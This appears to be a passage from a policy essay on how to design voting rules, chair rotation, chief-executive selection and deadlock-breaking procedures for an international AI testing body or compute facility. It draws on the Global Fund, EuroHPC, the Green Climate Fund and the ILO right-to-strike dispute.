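Under the first rule, the largest member has a veto, because the four smaller members together hold only 60 per cent of the votes and need 75. The member with 25 per cent does not have a veto, since the other four hold exactly 75 per cent. It would have one if the rule required *more than* 75 per cent.

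Under the third rule, a motion needs support from three of the five members (60 per cent), who must also contribute at least 60 per cent of the money. The largest member cannot block a motion alone, because the other four contribute exactly 60 per cent. If one other member joins it, the remaining three contribute at most 52 per cent and the motion fails. The three smallest members contribute only 35 per cent, but together they can block a motion because it would have only two supporters.

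Adding the count of members to the 60 per cent rule changes the result in only one of the 32 combinations of votes, when the two largest members support a motion and the other three oppose it. This combination matters most to the three smallest members because it determines whether two rich members can run the facility without them.

The combined rule is worse for the second-largest contributor. A motion passes if the largest member and any two others support it, or if all four others do. The member that pays 25 per cent therefore has the same power as the one that pays 8 per cent, and may well object to paying three times as much. This problem would not be obvious from the vote shares, so founders should list the winning combinations before they agree on a formula.

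Designers should also check how easily a member could buy a veto. If decisions need 60 per cent of the votes, a member that raises its share from 40 to 41 per cent gains a veto, because the others then hold only 59. In general, a member has a veto if its share is larger than 100 per cent minus the threshold. Capping each member's votes below that level would let members pay more without gaining a veto. The count of members also needs a safeguard, because a large contributor could invite friendly countries to join for a token payment. Requiring a minimum contribution for a vote would make this more expensive, but the minimum should be low enough for a poor country to afford.

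### Valuing chips, staff and model access

These calculations assume that everyone pays in money. An AI developer or chip company may prefer to give equipment, engineers or access to a model. Any formula that turns such gifts into votes gives the donor a reason to overstate their value.

The Council of the EU based the value of most non-cash contributions to EuroHPC on their cost. The contributor calculates the cost using its normal accounting methods, an independent auditor certifies the result, and EuroHPC can check the method if it has doubts. For votes on a particular supercomputer, a contribution in kind counts only if an independent expert or auditor has certified it beforehand. The timing matters because a board that valued a contribution after a dispute had begun would in effect be choosing the winner.

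Contributed chips have at least two plausible values, their production cost and their market price. If a manufacturer contributes processors that cost €30 million to make and would sell for €100 million, valuing them at cost gives it less than a third of the credit it would get at market price. Production cost is the safer basis for votes, although a government that bought the same chips would reasonably expect credit for the price it paid.

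Chips also lose value quickly. Suppose one member gives €100 million worth of chips at the start, and another pays €20 million a year for five years. If votes follow total contributions to date, the first member has 83 per cent of their combined votes in the first year and falls to 50 per cent only in the fifth. If the body instead spreads the value of the chips over five years, it credits each member with €20 million a year, and they have equal votes throughout. Spreading the value is fairer, but the founders have to choose a realistic lifetime for the chips.

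Under the 2026 amendment, a state can let EuroHPC use hours on its AI factory or gigafactory, but this machine time does not count as a contribution in kind. The Council of the EU expects states to offer only time that is available and not already committed. A price for spare hours would be hard to verify, and a state might offer them mainly when nobody else wanted the machine.

*Staff* are easier to value, but salaries are a poor measure. An engineer from a Californian company might cost ten times as much as an equally able one from Nairobi, so crediting salaries would give the company ten times the votes for the same work. Crediting a standard rate for each month of work at a given level avoids this. The secretariat should also be able to refuse a secondment, since an engineer who expects to return to a developer may find it hard to test that developer's model impartially.

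*Model access* should not earn votes. Letting outside testers examine an unreleased model has no market price, and the value of that access depends on how much they can see. More importantly, the developers who submitted the most models would gain the most votes on the rules for judging those models. On the example board, developers already have two seats in return for cooperation. Any further reward should be something other than votes, such as faster testing or early notice of a fault.

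### Computing time instead of votes

Members of a compute facility usually join because they want to use it, so a large contributor may prefer a fixed share of computing hours to extra votes. The contributor can plan its research around a guaranteed share, while extra votes only improve its chances of getting the schedule it wants. Smaller members also lose less than they would under weighted voting, because they keep an equal say over the rules.

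Such an entitlement can leave some hours for members that contribute little. If the five members above reserve 30 per cent of the hours for countries without a large computer, as suggested earlier, and divide the rest by contribution, they get 28, 17.5, 10.5, 8.4 and 5.6 per cent. The largest member gets 12 percentage points less than it would under a purely proportional division. It may accept this more readily if the reserve is set in the founding agreement than if the board can enlarge it every year.

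Computing hours cannot fully replace votes, because their value depends on decisions that other members may make later. A majority could sell the machine, move it to another country, delay an upgrade or impose security rules that a particular user can't meet. An emergency can also take priority over planned research. At EuroHPC, the executive director has to grant direct access when the Union requests it for a crisis, or for its security and defence. A contributor will therefore want a contract that protects its hours and states whose work gives way in an emergency. It will also want a vote on the few decisions that could make the contract worthless.

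A compute facility could follow EuroHPC by weighting votes only on buying, selling or closing a machine, and using equal votes to set access rules and choose the chief executive. For the weighted decisions, counting both money and members works better than a 75 per cent threshold, which would let the largest of the five members keep an obsolete machine running against everyone else's wishes.

A testing body has nothing comparable to divide. When it warns that a model can help attackers break into a power grid, countries can use the warning whether or not they paid for the test. The body could give large contributors priority for the tests they want, but money would then influence which dangers it looked for. The example board therefore keeps equal votes, since contributions already help decide who sits in its first group. A large contributor that still wants protection could receive audited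 accounts and a limit on how much its payment can rise each year, without taking votes from other members.

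## Rotating the chair and appointing the chief executive

Members with equal votes can still have unequal power if one of them runs the meetings. A chair who wants to keep the power-grid finding secret could put it last on a crowded agenda, or announce that everyone agrees before a hesitant member has spoken. The chair usually also presides over the appointment of the chief executive, whose influence on the institution may last longer than the chair's.

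### What a chair can decide

Controlling the agenda is often a chair's most useful power, because a board can't decide a question that never reaches it. The Global Fund (2011) limited this power in operating procedures written for a board meeting in Accra. The chairs and vice-chairs of the board and its committees drafted the agenda together, and the full board approved it at the start of each meeting. But the board's chair and vice-chair decided whether to admit motions that members submitted later, and the chair chose when the board would consider them.

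A chair may also declare consensus. Under the same procedures, a chair who believed there was clear consensus restated the decision and declared it made. Nobody counted votes, so a delegate following the debate in her third language had only a few seconds to object. If opinion was too divided, the chair could propose deferring the matter to the next meeting. Deferral can easily favour one side, because until then it has the same effect as a failed vote.

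Any voting member of the Global Fund's board can call a vote once efforts to reach consensus have failed, but a chair could insist that those efforts continue. A safer rule would let any three members demand a vote after two hours of debate.

Finally, a chair may *act between meetings*. The Global Fund's chair and vice-chair can jointly take urgent decisions on the board's behalf, and the chair decides if they disagree. They must immediately inform the board and explain the urgency. Under the 2011 procedures, they needed approval from a third of each voting group (four members per group) to call an emergency meeting in person, but the chair could act without any member's approval if a matter was too urgent for any meeting.

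The powers described above make the chair worth something like extra votes, so the other groups will want their turn. If the chair only kept the list of speakers, it would hardly matter if one group held the post for twenty years. Rotation evens out the chair's advantage only over many decisions, so it does little for a group that did not hold the chair in the year the board set its threshold for a dangerous model. For rare and important decisions, limiting the chair's powers protects the other groups better than rotation does.

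### Three ways to share the chair

The Global Fund's chair and vice-chair serve for three years, and the two posts alternate between the voting groups. Both act in a personal capacity and have no vote, so neither group gains or loses a vote when its candidate takes the chair. The current chair also has some reason for restraint, because the other group will hold the post next. Three years is long enough to learn the job and get to know donors, which matters because the chair also helps raise money. The main risk to trust is that a group may spend three years under a chair it dislikes, with a vice-chair who can't stop the chair's urgent decisions.

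A board loses continuity when its chair and vice-chair leave together, as the Global Fund's did in 2026. In June the Global Fund (2026) announced that Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, would become chair in late October, with Javier Hourcade Bellocq as vice-chair. The board selected them as a pair after searching for about six months. Hourcade Bellocq had represented affected communities on the board and served on the Fund's Technical Review Panel, so his experience should make up for some of what the board lost when their predecessors left.

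At the Multilateral Fund, the chair alternates every year between developed and developing countries. Neither side has to wait long, and a biased chair can do only limited harm. But on a board that meets twice a year, a one-year chair leads two meetings and spends the first learning the job. A difficult negotiation may pass through several chairs, and one side can stall until it holds the chair. The secretariat is also likely to gain influence, because its staff will often know more about past decisions than the chair. Yearly rotation therefore works best when the chair has few powers and most of the business is routine.

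Co-chairs, one from each group, share the chair's powers at the same time, so neither group has to wait its turn and neither co-chair can declare a false consensus alone. If their terms end in different years, one of them always has experience. But a dispute between the groups can become a dispute between the co-chairs, who can then fail together, as the Green Climate Fund's co-chairs did in July 2018. A designer can reduce this risk by setting a separate rule for each power. For example, either co-chair could add an agenda item, but both would have to agree before declaring consensus.

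### A troika of past, present and next chairs

The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023, had a different host each time and no permanent organisation. Before the 2025 Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the previous, current and next hosts form a group, or troika, to help coordinate the agenda over several years. Part of the staff would stay on from one summit to the next. A core group of leading AI countries would choose each host two years ahead by voting on bids, rotating between regions where possible. Each host would keep the final say over what its own summit produced.

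Velasco and colleagues worried about continuity because the first hosts had expertise in the safety of advanced AI that later hosts might lack, and each summit built on commitments from the one before. A board could use a troika for the same reason, but because a board also spends money and makes binding rules, it would have to decide which of the chair's powers the three people share.

A troika of the past, current and next chairs works poorly when the chair alternates yearly between two groups, because the past and next chairs both come from the other group and outnumber the current chair. If three groups take turns, each troika has one person from each group.

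The example board has three groups, so it could use a troika with one-year turns as chair. Each person would serve three years, first as incoming chair, then as chair, then as outgoing chair, so only one of the three would change each year. They would have no votes and would sit in addition to the eighteen voting members. The chair would run meetings, but two of the three would have to agree on the agenda and on urgent decisions. A chair whose home government or employer has a stake in a finding would hand over to one of the other two. The non-state group should not nominate anyone who works for a developer, because that person might have to hand over frequently.

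This arrangement would be slower in an emergency, and an incoming chair might lose her job at home before her turn. The board could let the chair send a confidential warning to power-grid operators without the other two's agreement, but require all three to agree before delaying a finding.

### How the Global Fund chooses its executive director

Groups can rotate the chair every year or every three years, but a chief executive needs a longer term to run a secretariat well. The Global Fund's executive director serves a four-year term and can serve a second (Global Fund, 2024), so a group that dislikes the choice may have to work with that person for eight years.

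A nomination committee, helped by a recruitment firm, first reduces the applicants to four or five finalists. The Global Fund (2026) described the rest of the procedure to its board in February, before the search formally opened:

1. *Straw poll.* Each member gives 5 points to their first choice, 3 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the fourth. The result is not binding. If it shows a very clear consensus, the board can skip the elimination rounds.
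2. *Elimination rounds.* Members award points again, and the candidate with the fewest drops out. The board repeats this until one candidate remains.
3. *Final vote.* Members vote yes or no on that candidate, who needs the usual seven of ten votes in each voting group.

The ballots are secret, and members may not use phones or computers in the room. If two candidates tie for last place, the one with more points from first and second preferences stays in. If they are still tied, the board votes again. If that vote is also tied, both drop out, unless they are the last two.

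Because members don't have to rank every candidate, the points system can defeat a candidate whom most of the board prefers. Suppose two finalists remain. Eleven members give the first 5 points and the second 3, while the other nine give the second 5 points and the first none. The second wins by 78 points to 55. The board could prevent this by giving each member a single vote once only two candidates remain.

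### When the leading candidate fails the final vote

The points combine both groups, but the final vote counts each group separately, so a candidate can have the most points and still lose the vote. Suppose the Global Fund's twenty members must choose among three finalists, Abara, Berg and Costa.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on the donor side | Abara | Costa | Berg |
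| 4 on the recipient side | Abara | Costa | Berg |
| 6 on the recipient side | Berg | Costa | Abara |

In the first round, Abara gets 76 points, Costa 60 and Berg 44, so Berg drops out. In the second round, Abara beats Costa by 88 points to 72. The six members who ranked Abara last then vote against her. She fails because she gets all ten votes on the donor side but only four of the seven she needs on the other. Costa, whom every member ranked second, might well have passed.

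The Global Fund's procedure lowers the threshold for Abara in three steps rather than going back to Costa. She first needs two thirds of the whole board and more than half of each group, then two thirds of the whole board alone, and finally more than half of the board. With 14 of 20 votes, she fails at the first step and passes at the second, even though six of the ten recipient-side members oppose her.

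Both sides know these steps in advance, so a group that is confident it has the votes has little reason to compromise. At the last step, a united group needs only one ally to reach 11 votes. The requirement for two-thirds support in each group therefore protects a group only if the other side would rather find an agreed candidate than continue to the last step.

The procedure makes a long vacancy less likely, and because the board approved it before anyone knew who the candidates would be, nobody could tailor it to a favourite. But it is a poor model for an AI testing body, whose chief executive would have to persuade governments and companies to hand over models voluntarily.

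Before a search begins, the board should decide which candidate it will consider next if the leading candidate doesn't win enough votes, how far it may lower the voting threshold, and who will run the secretariat if no candidate reaches it. Voting on the runner-up next would encourage that candidate's supporters to block the leading candidate.

A better procedure would begin with a secret ballot in which each member marks every finalist they could accept. Only finalists who meet the final threshold would go on to a count of preferences. In the example, if members accepted their first two choices, only Costa would qualify. A group could still sabotage the ballot by marking only its favourite. If no finalist qualified, the board could repeat the ballot once and, if that failed, reopen the search under an acting chief executive who could not apply for the job.

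The example board should keep the rule already suggested for this appointment, *no group opposed*, throughout the selection, because a lower threshold would let two groups impose a chief executive on the third.

### The selections of 2012, 2017 and 2026

The Global Fund first used this kind of scoring in 2012. According to Rivers, in *Global Fund Board Selects Mark Dybul*, two of the four finalists had very similar totals, and further voting did not clearly separate them. The board then held a formal vote on Mark Dybul, who had the highest score, and nobody voted against him. This suggests that members who preferred the other candidate accepted the score as a fair way to decide.

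*Global Fund board restarts executive director search process* (Saldinger, 2017) reported that in the next selection, the board was due to choose among three finalists in February 2017 but restarted the search instead. Health Policy Watch's *US Candidates Among Those Shortlisted in Contentious Global Fund Leadership Race* (2026) attributes the failure to a blocking minority. It also describes an anonymous email criticising the vetting of candidates, a finalist's withdrawal and a leak to the *New York Times*, so the voting rule was probably not the only cause. The board approved the falling thresholds that October and appointed Peter Sands in November. The Fund's 2026 paper says that the procedure worked well in 2017, but this is true only of the second attempt.

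The 2026 selection was also contentious but finished on schedule. In June, Health Policy Watch named several Americans as reported candidates, one of whom denied applying. It also reported that the nomination committee had dropped the only applicant endorsed by the German government. After rumours of another restart, the Fund said on 7 July that the selection would go ahead, according to Health Policy Watch. The Global Fund (2026) named five finalists on 30 September, and on 28 October the board appointed Dybul, who had led the Fund from 2013 to 2017, for a four-year term starting in early 2027.

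Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* that observers had largely expected Dybul's appointment and that, according to unnamed sources, the US administration strongly supported him. His experience was also an obvious argument for him, so this support doesn't show that American pressure decided the appointment. The Fund keeps the ballots in a confidential file, so it is unclear whether he won two thirds of each group or needed one of the lower thresholds.

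The Fund also keeps the names of unsuccessful applicants secret indefinitely, unless they become finalists. The Global Fund (2026) argues that confidentiality is fair to candidates and lets the committee speak freely. Jirair Ratevosian, a former board member, wants candidates to present their plans at open forums before the committee narrows the field, though the board would still make the appointment. At an AI testing body, early publicity might deter good applicants who still work for a developer. Limiting the forum to finalists would protect them, but outsiders still could not tell whether the committee had removed someone for political reasons.

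The timing of the appointment was also a problem, because the chair, vice-chair and executive director were all due to change within about six months. This overlap arose because the board had voted in 2024 to extend Sands's term from March 2026 to the end of 2026, to keep him through a fundraising round. If the example board used a troika, a new chief executive would always have a chair with at least a year's experience of the work and an outgoing chair with two.

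## Preventing and breaking deadlock between blocs

The board of the Green Climate Fund, a UN fund that pays for climate projects in developing countries, has twelve members from developed countries and twelve from developing ones. The fund's 2011 founding document requires the board to decide by consensus and to adopt a procedure for cases in which every attempt at consensus has failed. By July 2018, when the board's co-chairs failed together, the board had still not agreed on that procedure, so any one member could veto a decision.

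Two governments had recently used this veto power. According to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*, the United Kingdom refused in 2017 to back grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay. In 2018 the United States blocked a Chinese project, although it had withheld $2 billion it had promised the climate fund. A voting rule can deal with a lone objector, because the other 23 members can outvote it. Deadlock between two halves of a board is harder to break, because neither half can pass anything without some of the other's votes.

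### The meeting of July 2018

The Green Climate Fund's board met for four days in Songdo, South Korea, with projects worth nearly $1 billion waiting for approval. The developing-country co-chair, Paul Oquist of Nicaragua, did not attend, reportedly because of political turmoil at home. According to *At the UN's Green Climate Fund, the honeymoon is over* (Arkin, 2018), members could not choose a replacement, and nobody had consulted the developing countries about the agenda. These two problems took up almost half the meeting. The other co-chair, Lennart Båge of Sweden, could have consulted the developing countries himself but may have been waiting for Oquist to reply.

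The next dispute was over replenishment, the periodic round in which governments promise new money. Down To Earth reports that members disagreed about which policies had to be in place first, what kind of review the climate fund needed, and whether the board or the contributors should run the process. The matter was urgent because exchange-rate losses and the unpaid American pledge had left a gap of about $3 billion. Developing countries proposed moving on to the projects while advisers worked on the replenishment text. The board refused, and the meeting ended without a decision on any project. The executive director, Howard Bamsey, resigned during the meeting, citing personal reasons.

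Much of Arkin's account comes from Zaheer Fakir, South Africa's board member, and donors might explain the refusal differently. Even so, two modest rules would probably have saved the projects: a deputy for each co-chair, and a fixed time for project approvals that no other item could displace. Neither rule would have settled who controls replenishment, but the projects did not depend on that.

### The voting rule of 2019

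In 2014 developed countries asked for votes on the climate fund's board in proportion to their contributions, and developing countries rejected the idea. By 2019 the developed countries were asking only for a way to vote when consensus failed. In *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making*, Bose (2019) cites unnamed sources who called this a condition for new contributions. Bose writes for Third World Network, a Malaysian non-profit that opposes donor control of the fund, so his reports are likely to be more sympathetic to the developing countries.

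*Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (Bose, 2019) describes the arguments of several developing-country members who resisted. Egypt's member, Wael Aboulmagd, said nobody had shown that the lack of a voting rule was a serious problem. He and the members from Brazil and Saudi Arabia also wanted to exempt some matters from voting, above all developing countries' access to grants and other finance. Brazil's member noted that donors at other institutions had already denied grants to certain developing countries, but he also thought that no single member should have a veto.

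The Green Climate Fund's co-chairs proposed a threshold of two thirds of all votes cast and two thirds on each side. Board members could not agree on this, so eight of them, four from each side, negotiated a text overnight. The board adopted it at 3 a.m. on 9 July, a day after the meeting was due to end. The Fund's *Report on the activities of the Co-Chairs* (2019) confirms that voting is only a "last resort".

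Under the new rule, a motion passes if at least four fifths of the members present and voting support it, unless four or more members from either the developed or the developing countries vote against it. When all 24 members vote, a motion needs 20 votes, and it fails even with 20 if all four opponents come from the same side. The co-chairs' proposal would have allowed a motion to pass with eight opponents, four on each side.

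The board also exempted several matters from voting, so a single member can still veto a decision on any of them. These include policies that would shut particular developing countries out of a type of finance, contributions that donors restrict to certain regions or sectors, changes to the board's rules, and the closure of the climate fund.

The new rule did not help every developing country equally. Liberia's board member, Jeremiah Sokan, pointed out that the least developed countries have only one seat, so they now needed three allies to block a motion they could previously have vetoed alone. Yet Climate Home News reports that some of the countries hardest hit by climate change had already sided with donors, because they wanted money to flow faster. The last holdouts were Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran. Losing its own veto may be worthwhile for a very poor country, because the other 23 members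 lose theirs too.

### Deciding when consensus has failed

Before the board can vote, the co-chairs must jointly determine that members have exhausted all efforts at consensus. They have to consult every member first, and consider how often the board has discussed the matter, how urgent it is and how many members object. If a member disputes their determination, it stands only if four fifths of those voting confirm it.

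This procedure gives each side extra ways to stop a motion. Each side supplies one co-chair and the two must act jointly, so either can prevent a vote by insisting that there is still room to talk. If both agree that talks have failed and a member objects, any five of the 24 members can still prevent a vote, because the other 19 fall short of four fifths.

*Green Fund Board wrangles over decision-making procedures* (Bose, 2021) describes the board's first serious argument about these provisions, at its online meeting of June and July 2021. The board was considering a draft framework for measuring what projects achieve, and on the first day members from both sides said they could not accept it. The US member asked the co-chairs to determine whether efforts at consensus were exhausted. The co-chairs sent the draft to three members from each side and, when this group ran out of time, decided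 that there was still room for discussion.

Developed-country members objected to that decision. The climate fund's lawyers advised that the board should vote on it, because members could challenge any determination by the co-chairs. Aboulmagd, who helped draft the 2019 rule, argued that the drafters had meant members to challenge only a finding that consensus *had* failed. The co-chairs followed the lawyers' advice. Twelve members supported their determination, eight opposed it and four abstained.

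Twelve of the 20 votes, or 60 per cent, were for confirming that talks could continue, but confirmation required 80 per cent. The board had not decided that the talks were over either, since only eight members took that view. If both answers need 80 per cent, a board this divided can confirm neither. The co-chairs returned the draft to the small group, which settled it by the last day.

The quarrel is even stranger because the developed countries would probably have gained little from winning it. If the board had voted on the framework itself, four developing-country members could have defeated it. Aboulmagd, speaking for the African members, complained that the argument over procedure had taken time from substantive matters.

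### Replenishment again in 2026

Eight years after the failed meeting in Songdo, the Green Climate Fund's board again quarrelled over how to launch a replenishment, this time in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, from 29 June to 2 July 2026 (Chatterjee, 2026, *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles*). The draft decision's annex on contributions would have opened the fund to more kinds of contributor, allowed guarantees as well as money, and relaxed limits on loans.

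Developed countries supported the annex because their budgets were shrinking. France's member said that five countries supplied two thirds of the money and that this was hard to justify to French taxpayers. The United Kingdom had announced earlier in the year that it would halve its current pledge. Developing countries answered that rich countries have a legal duty to pay under the climate treaties, and that new contributors should not replace them. They also wanted a purely procedural decision, since the board was due to discuss contributions later.

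A small group met alongside the main session and dropped the annex. The final text, reproduced in the Green Climate Fund's *Board decisions*, launches the process for 2028–2031 and leaves the disputed matter to two separate policies, which the board must finish considering by its April 2027 meeting. Several donors were openly unhappy, and France's member listed what he had given up. But the board approved ten projects worth $369.1 million at the same meeting, whereas in 2018 the dispute over replenishment had helped prevent a decision on any project.

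A vote might not have been possible here even if the co-chairs had wanted one. Saudi Arabia's member described the part of the draft on the priorities of new kinds of contributor as "earmarking just phrased in a different way". If he was right, the policy fell under the exemption for contributions with restrictions on their use and needed consensus.

There is little evidence that the 2019 rule has directly changed the board's decisions. The 2021 vote was about procedure, and small groups settled both that dispute and the one in 2026. Neither Bose nor Chatterjee mentions a project or policy that the board adopted by vote, though their reports cover only three meetings.

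The rule may have changed how members bargain. In 2018 the United States blocked the Chinese project outright. In 2021 it declined to support a $170.9 million energy programme that included Ethiopia, because of a US law on human rights, but said it did not want to block consensus. The prospect of losing a vote may have made it more restrained, but the American government had also changed, and the 2019 procedure gives members formal ways to record a reservation without stopping a decision. These are useful in themselves, because they let a government satisfy its parliament without using a veto.

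### The right to strike at the ILO

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labour standards, has a Governing Body with 28 seats for governments, 14 for employers and 14 for workers. If all 56 members vote and a simple majority is enough, employers or workers can win with the support of 15 governments. The governments can therefore settle a dispute between the other two groups, which nobody on the climate fund's board can do. Even so, one dispute between employers and workers went unresolved for more than three decades.

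The dispute concerned Convention 87, a 1948 treaty on freedom of association that does not mention strikes. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) traces the history. The Governing Body appoints independent experts to review how countries apply the ILO's treaties. In 1959 these experts suggested that a ban on strikes might breach the convention, and by 1992 they had concluded that the convention covered strikes. Employers' representatives began to challenge this reading in 1989, and workers' representatives defended it.

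The employers also objected to the experts doing the interpreting, arguing that the experts' comments undermined a system in which governments, employers and workers negotiate standards together. This is a legal version of the difficulty with technical panels described earlier, because the employers thought the experts were making a new rule when the experts thought they were applying an existing one.

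The dispute became a deadlock in 2012. Each year a committee with delegates from all three groups chooses a list of countries that may be breaking labour treaties and discusses their cases. That year the employers would not discuss any case that involved Convention 87 or a right to strike, and the two sides could not agree on a list. The committee therefore discussed no cases, including any about unrelated matters such as forced labour.

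The committee later returned to work, but since 2012 it has omitted the right to strike from its conclusions on cases under Convention 87. Negotiations continued and, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, produced a "joint agreement" that did not resolve whether the convention protects strikes. Compromise was difficult because the convention either protects strikes or does not. The two sides could negotiate the limits of such a right only if they first agreed that it existed.

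The ILO's constitution already provided a way to resolve the deadlock, since it sends disputes over the meaning of a labour treaty to the International Court of Justice. In 2013 the employers argued that only the Court had the authority to interpret such treaties, but they opposed a referral when the workers' group asked for one in July 2023. The International Organisation of Employers' *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* says that workers and some governments voted for the referral, while employers and many other governments argued against it. The Governing Body approved the referral on 10 November 2023.

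### What the Court decided

The Court published its opinion on 21 May 2026, two and a half years after the Governing Body asked for an urgent answer. By ten votes to four, it found that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. The convention lets workers' organisations organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", and the majority held that strikes can fall within the ordinary meaning of "activities". The majority also gave weight to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies and to other human rights treaties. It did not claim that every country bound by the convention agreed, because several had disputed this reading.

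The dissenting judges thought the majority had gone beyond the text. Judge Xue Hanqin called the opinion "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation", according to *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, a UN News report reprinted by the Orlando Advocate. The opinion is not legally binding, though courts and governments are likely to take it seriously.

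The Court declined to define the scope of the right to strike or the conditions for using it. *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that this leaves the limits to national law. A dispute about whether nurses or air traffic controllers may strike could therefore divide the ILO's committee much as before.

In their original request, the workers had also asked whether the experts were competent to find a right to strike in the convention and to specify its limits. The Governing Body removed this question before it voted. Some participants still asked the Court to consider the wider dispute, but the judges refused because the Governing Body had left the question out on purpose. The employers' objection to the experts' authority therefore remains partly unanswered, although the Court said it could give great weight to the supervisory bodies'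 conclusions.

The International Trade Union Confederation said the opinion restored legal certainty, according to STTK's *ITUC welcomes ICJ confirmation that the right to strike is protected* (2026). The Governing Body was due to consider the opinion in November 2026. Whether it ends the deadlock will depend on whether the committee starts drawing conclusions about strikes again.

### A vote after a fixed time

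The climate fund's experience suggests that a board should not have to decide whether consensus has failed before it can vote. Aboulmagd asked in 2019 for an objective checklist, but the fund's procedure still leaves that decision to the co-chairs' judgement. A time limit is easier to apply. On the example board, the rule suggested earlier would let any three members demand a vote after two hours of debate. If the board failed to reach consensus on the budget, the danger threshold or another major decision at one meeting, it could vote at the next.

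The opposing argument is that members who know a vote is coming may stop negotiating. This risk is real under a simple majority but smaller under *no group opposed*, because a motion's supporters would usually still have to make concessions to each group.

The staff survey in Forethought's overview gives this approach some support, because it linked consensus rules to weaker problem-solving. That finding deserves some caution, since staff who have to wait for decisions have particular reason to dislike consensus. The same staff associated thorough deliberation among diplomats with stronger problem-solving and greater legitimacy, so long discussions may be useful if members cannot prolong them indefinitely. They also rated organisations with autonomous secretariats as better at solving problems, which suggests that giving the board fewer matters to decide could also reduce deadlock.

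A vote cannot break every deadlock. If four host states on the example board reject a budget, the motion fails no matter how quickly it comes to a vote, and the body's other rules determine what happens next.

### Deadlines with a consequence

The climate fund's board settled its 2019, 2021 and 2026 disputes on the last day of the meeting or during the following night. Members seem to make their final concessions only when time is running out. But the July 2018 meeting ended with nothing settled, so a deadline alone is not enough to produce agreement.

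In 2019 missing the deadline would have had consequences, because governments were due to pledge new money that autumn. The same decision set up secret ballots for choosing among several options, and asked the co-chairs to propose by the 24th meeting what should happen if a member refused to accept the result of a ballot. This deadline was much weaker, because nothing would happen if they missed it. The Green Climate Fund's *B.32/10* shows that the board adopted the next steps only at its 32nd meeting. The April 2027 deadline for the two contribution policies has the same weakness, since the decision does not specify what follows if members fail to agree.

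A deadline with a consequence favours the group that minds the consequence least. In 2019 the donors could have kept their money, while many developing countries urgently needed it. The founders of an AI body should look for a consequence that every group would dislike but none would find disastrous. For instance, if the example board can't agree on a revised danger threshold by a fixed date, the technical panel could publish its own recommendation while the existing threshold stays in force. Developers who wanted a higher threshold would not get it by waiting, and members who wanted a lower one could use the panel's evidence in the next attempt.

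### Separating disputes from routine work

In 2012 and 2018, a dispute over one subject stopped work on many others. The board of an AI testing body could lose a whole meeting the same way if the home government refused to discuss accreditation or the budget until the other governments dropped the power-grid finding.

The climate fund did better in 2026, when it launched the replenishment and approved projects while leaving the contributions policy for later. The ILO's committee also recovered by putting the right to strike aside, but this favored employers, who had wanted it to say nothing about strikes. It drew no conclusions about them for over a decade. Before splitting off a disputed item, a board should therefore check whether one side benefits from the delay, and set an interim rule if one clearly does.

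Package deals can also help members agree. In 2019, developed countries wanted a voting rule and developing countries wanted new money, and both sides might have refused to compromise if the board had strictly separated the two issues. It makes sense to allow such bargains for rare reforms, such as a new division of seats, but to keep them out of routine work. A compute facility could reserve the first day of each board meeting for its ranked applications, and an evaluation body could do the same for accreditation appointments and the annual test plan. Items that the secretariat had circulated a month earlier would stay on the agenda unless more than half the board voted to remove them. If the ILO's experts had drawn up a default list of the most serious cases, the committee might have kept working in 2012.

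### A budget that continues by default

Neither history includes a test of a default budget, so the argument for one rests mostly on reasoning. The need is clear enough, since the climate panel ended its October 2026 session without a budget for the following year. Under a default rule, the previous budget continues until the board adopts a new one. If a testing body spent €24 million last year, its secretariat could spend €2 million a month on existing work but could not start new programmes.

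If the default budget is much lower than the current one, a group that wants the body to test less can get its way by blocking every proposal. A frozen budget has the same effect more slowly. If costs rise by 4 per cent a year, €24 million buys about 7.5 per cent less after two years. Adjusting the default for inflation avoids this. An expiry date would be a mistake, because a group could then close the body by waiting.

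Under a default budget, members who are satisfied with the current level of testing would have little reason to agree to an increase. This drawback is tolerable, because without a default the body might have to dismiss its testers every January. A default budget also permits spending without making anyone pay. When the United Kingdom halved its pledge to the climate fund, no voting rule could make up the shortfall. The body therefore needs a reserve, perhaps equal to six months of running costs, which the founders could build up from the first contributions.

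### Small groups and mediators

Small groups ended all three of the climate fund's later disputes. Each group had equal numbers of members from each side, and the 2019 group included the members from Egypt and Saudi Arabia, two of the last three holdouts. Including them probably made the agreement more durable, because the members most likely to object had written part of it. A group of moderates would have agreed on a text sooner, but the full board might not have approved it.

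The members of these groups had a stake in the result, so the groups are better evidence for small negotiations than for outside mediation. A neutral mediator might help when members no longer trust the chair. In 2026, Saudi Arabia's member complained that a co-chair had heavily edited the secretariat's draft, which the Dutch member denied. A mediator who had no vote and represented no government could have written a draft without attracting the same suspicion.

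If a motion fails to win consensus, the example board could refer it to six members, two from each group, before voting at its next meeting. At least two of the six should be opponents of the motion. The six could bargain over how many hours of computing time to reserve for poorer countries, because the two sides can settle on a number in between. The ILO's long negotiations suggest that the six would have less success with a question that has only two answers.

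### Sending a question to outside judges

Adjudication is better suited to questions that judges or arbitrators can answer from a text. Suppose the home government argues that the power-grid finding concerns a military matter and so falls outside the testing body's mandate. Outside arbitrators could decide this by reading the founding agreement. They would be no better than the board at deciding how much risk from a model is tolerable, because no text contains the answer.

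The ILO's constitution sends disputes over treaties to the Court, but in practice a majority of the Governing Body had to agree to the referral, which took ten years from the employers' own appeal to the Court's authority. This experience suggests that any four members of an AI board should be able to refer a legal question. Each side should also be able to add its own question, so that a majority cannot exclude the part of the dispute it would rather avoid.

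Speed matters even more, because a leading laboratory that releases a model about every two months could release fifteen in the two and a half years the Court took. The founders could instead appoint three arbitrators in advance and give them 30 days to make a binding decision. The secretariat would withhold the finding during that time and publish it under the disclosure rule if the arbitrators missed their deadline. Members might refer questions just to delay publication, so the rules should allow only one referral per finding.

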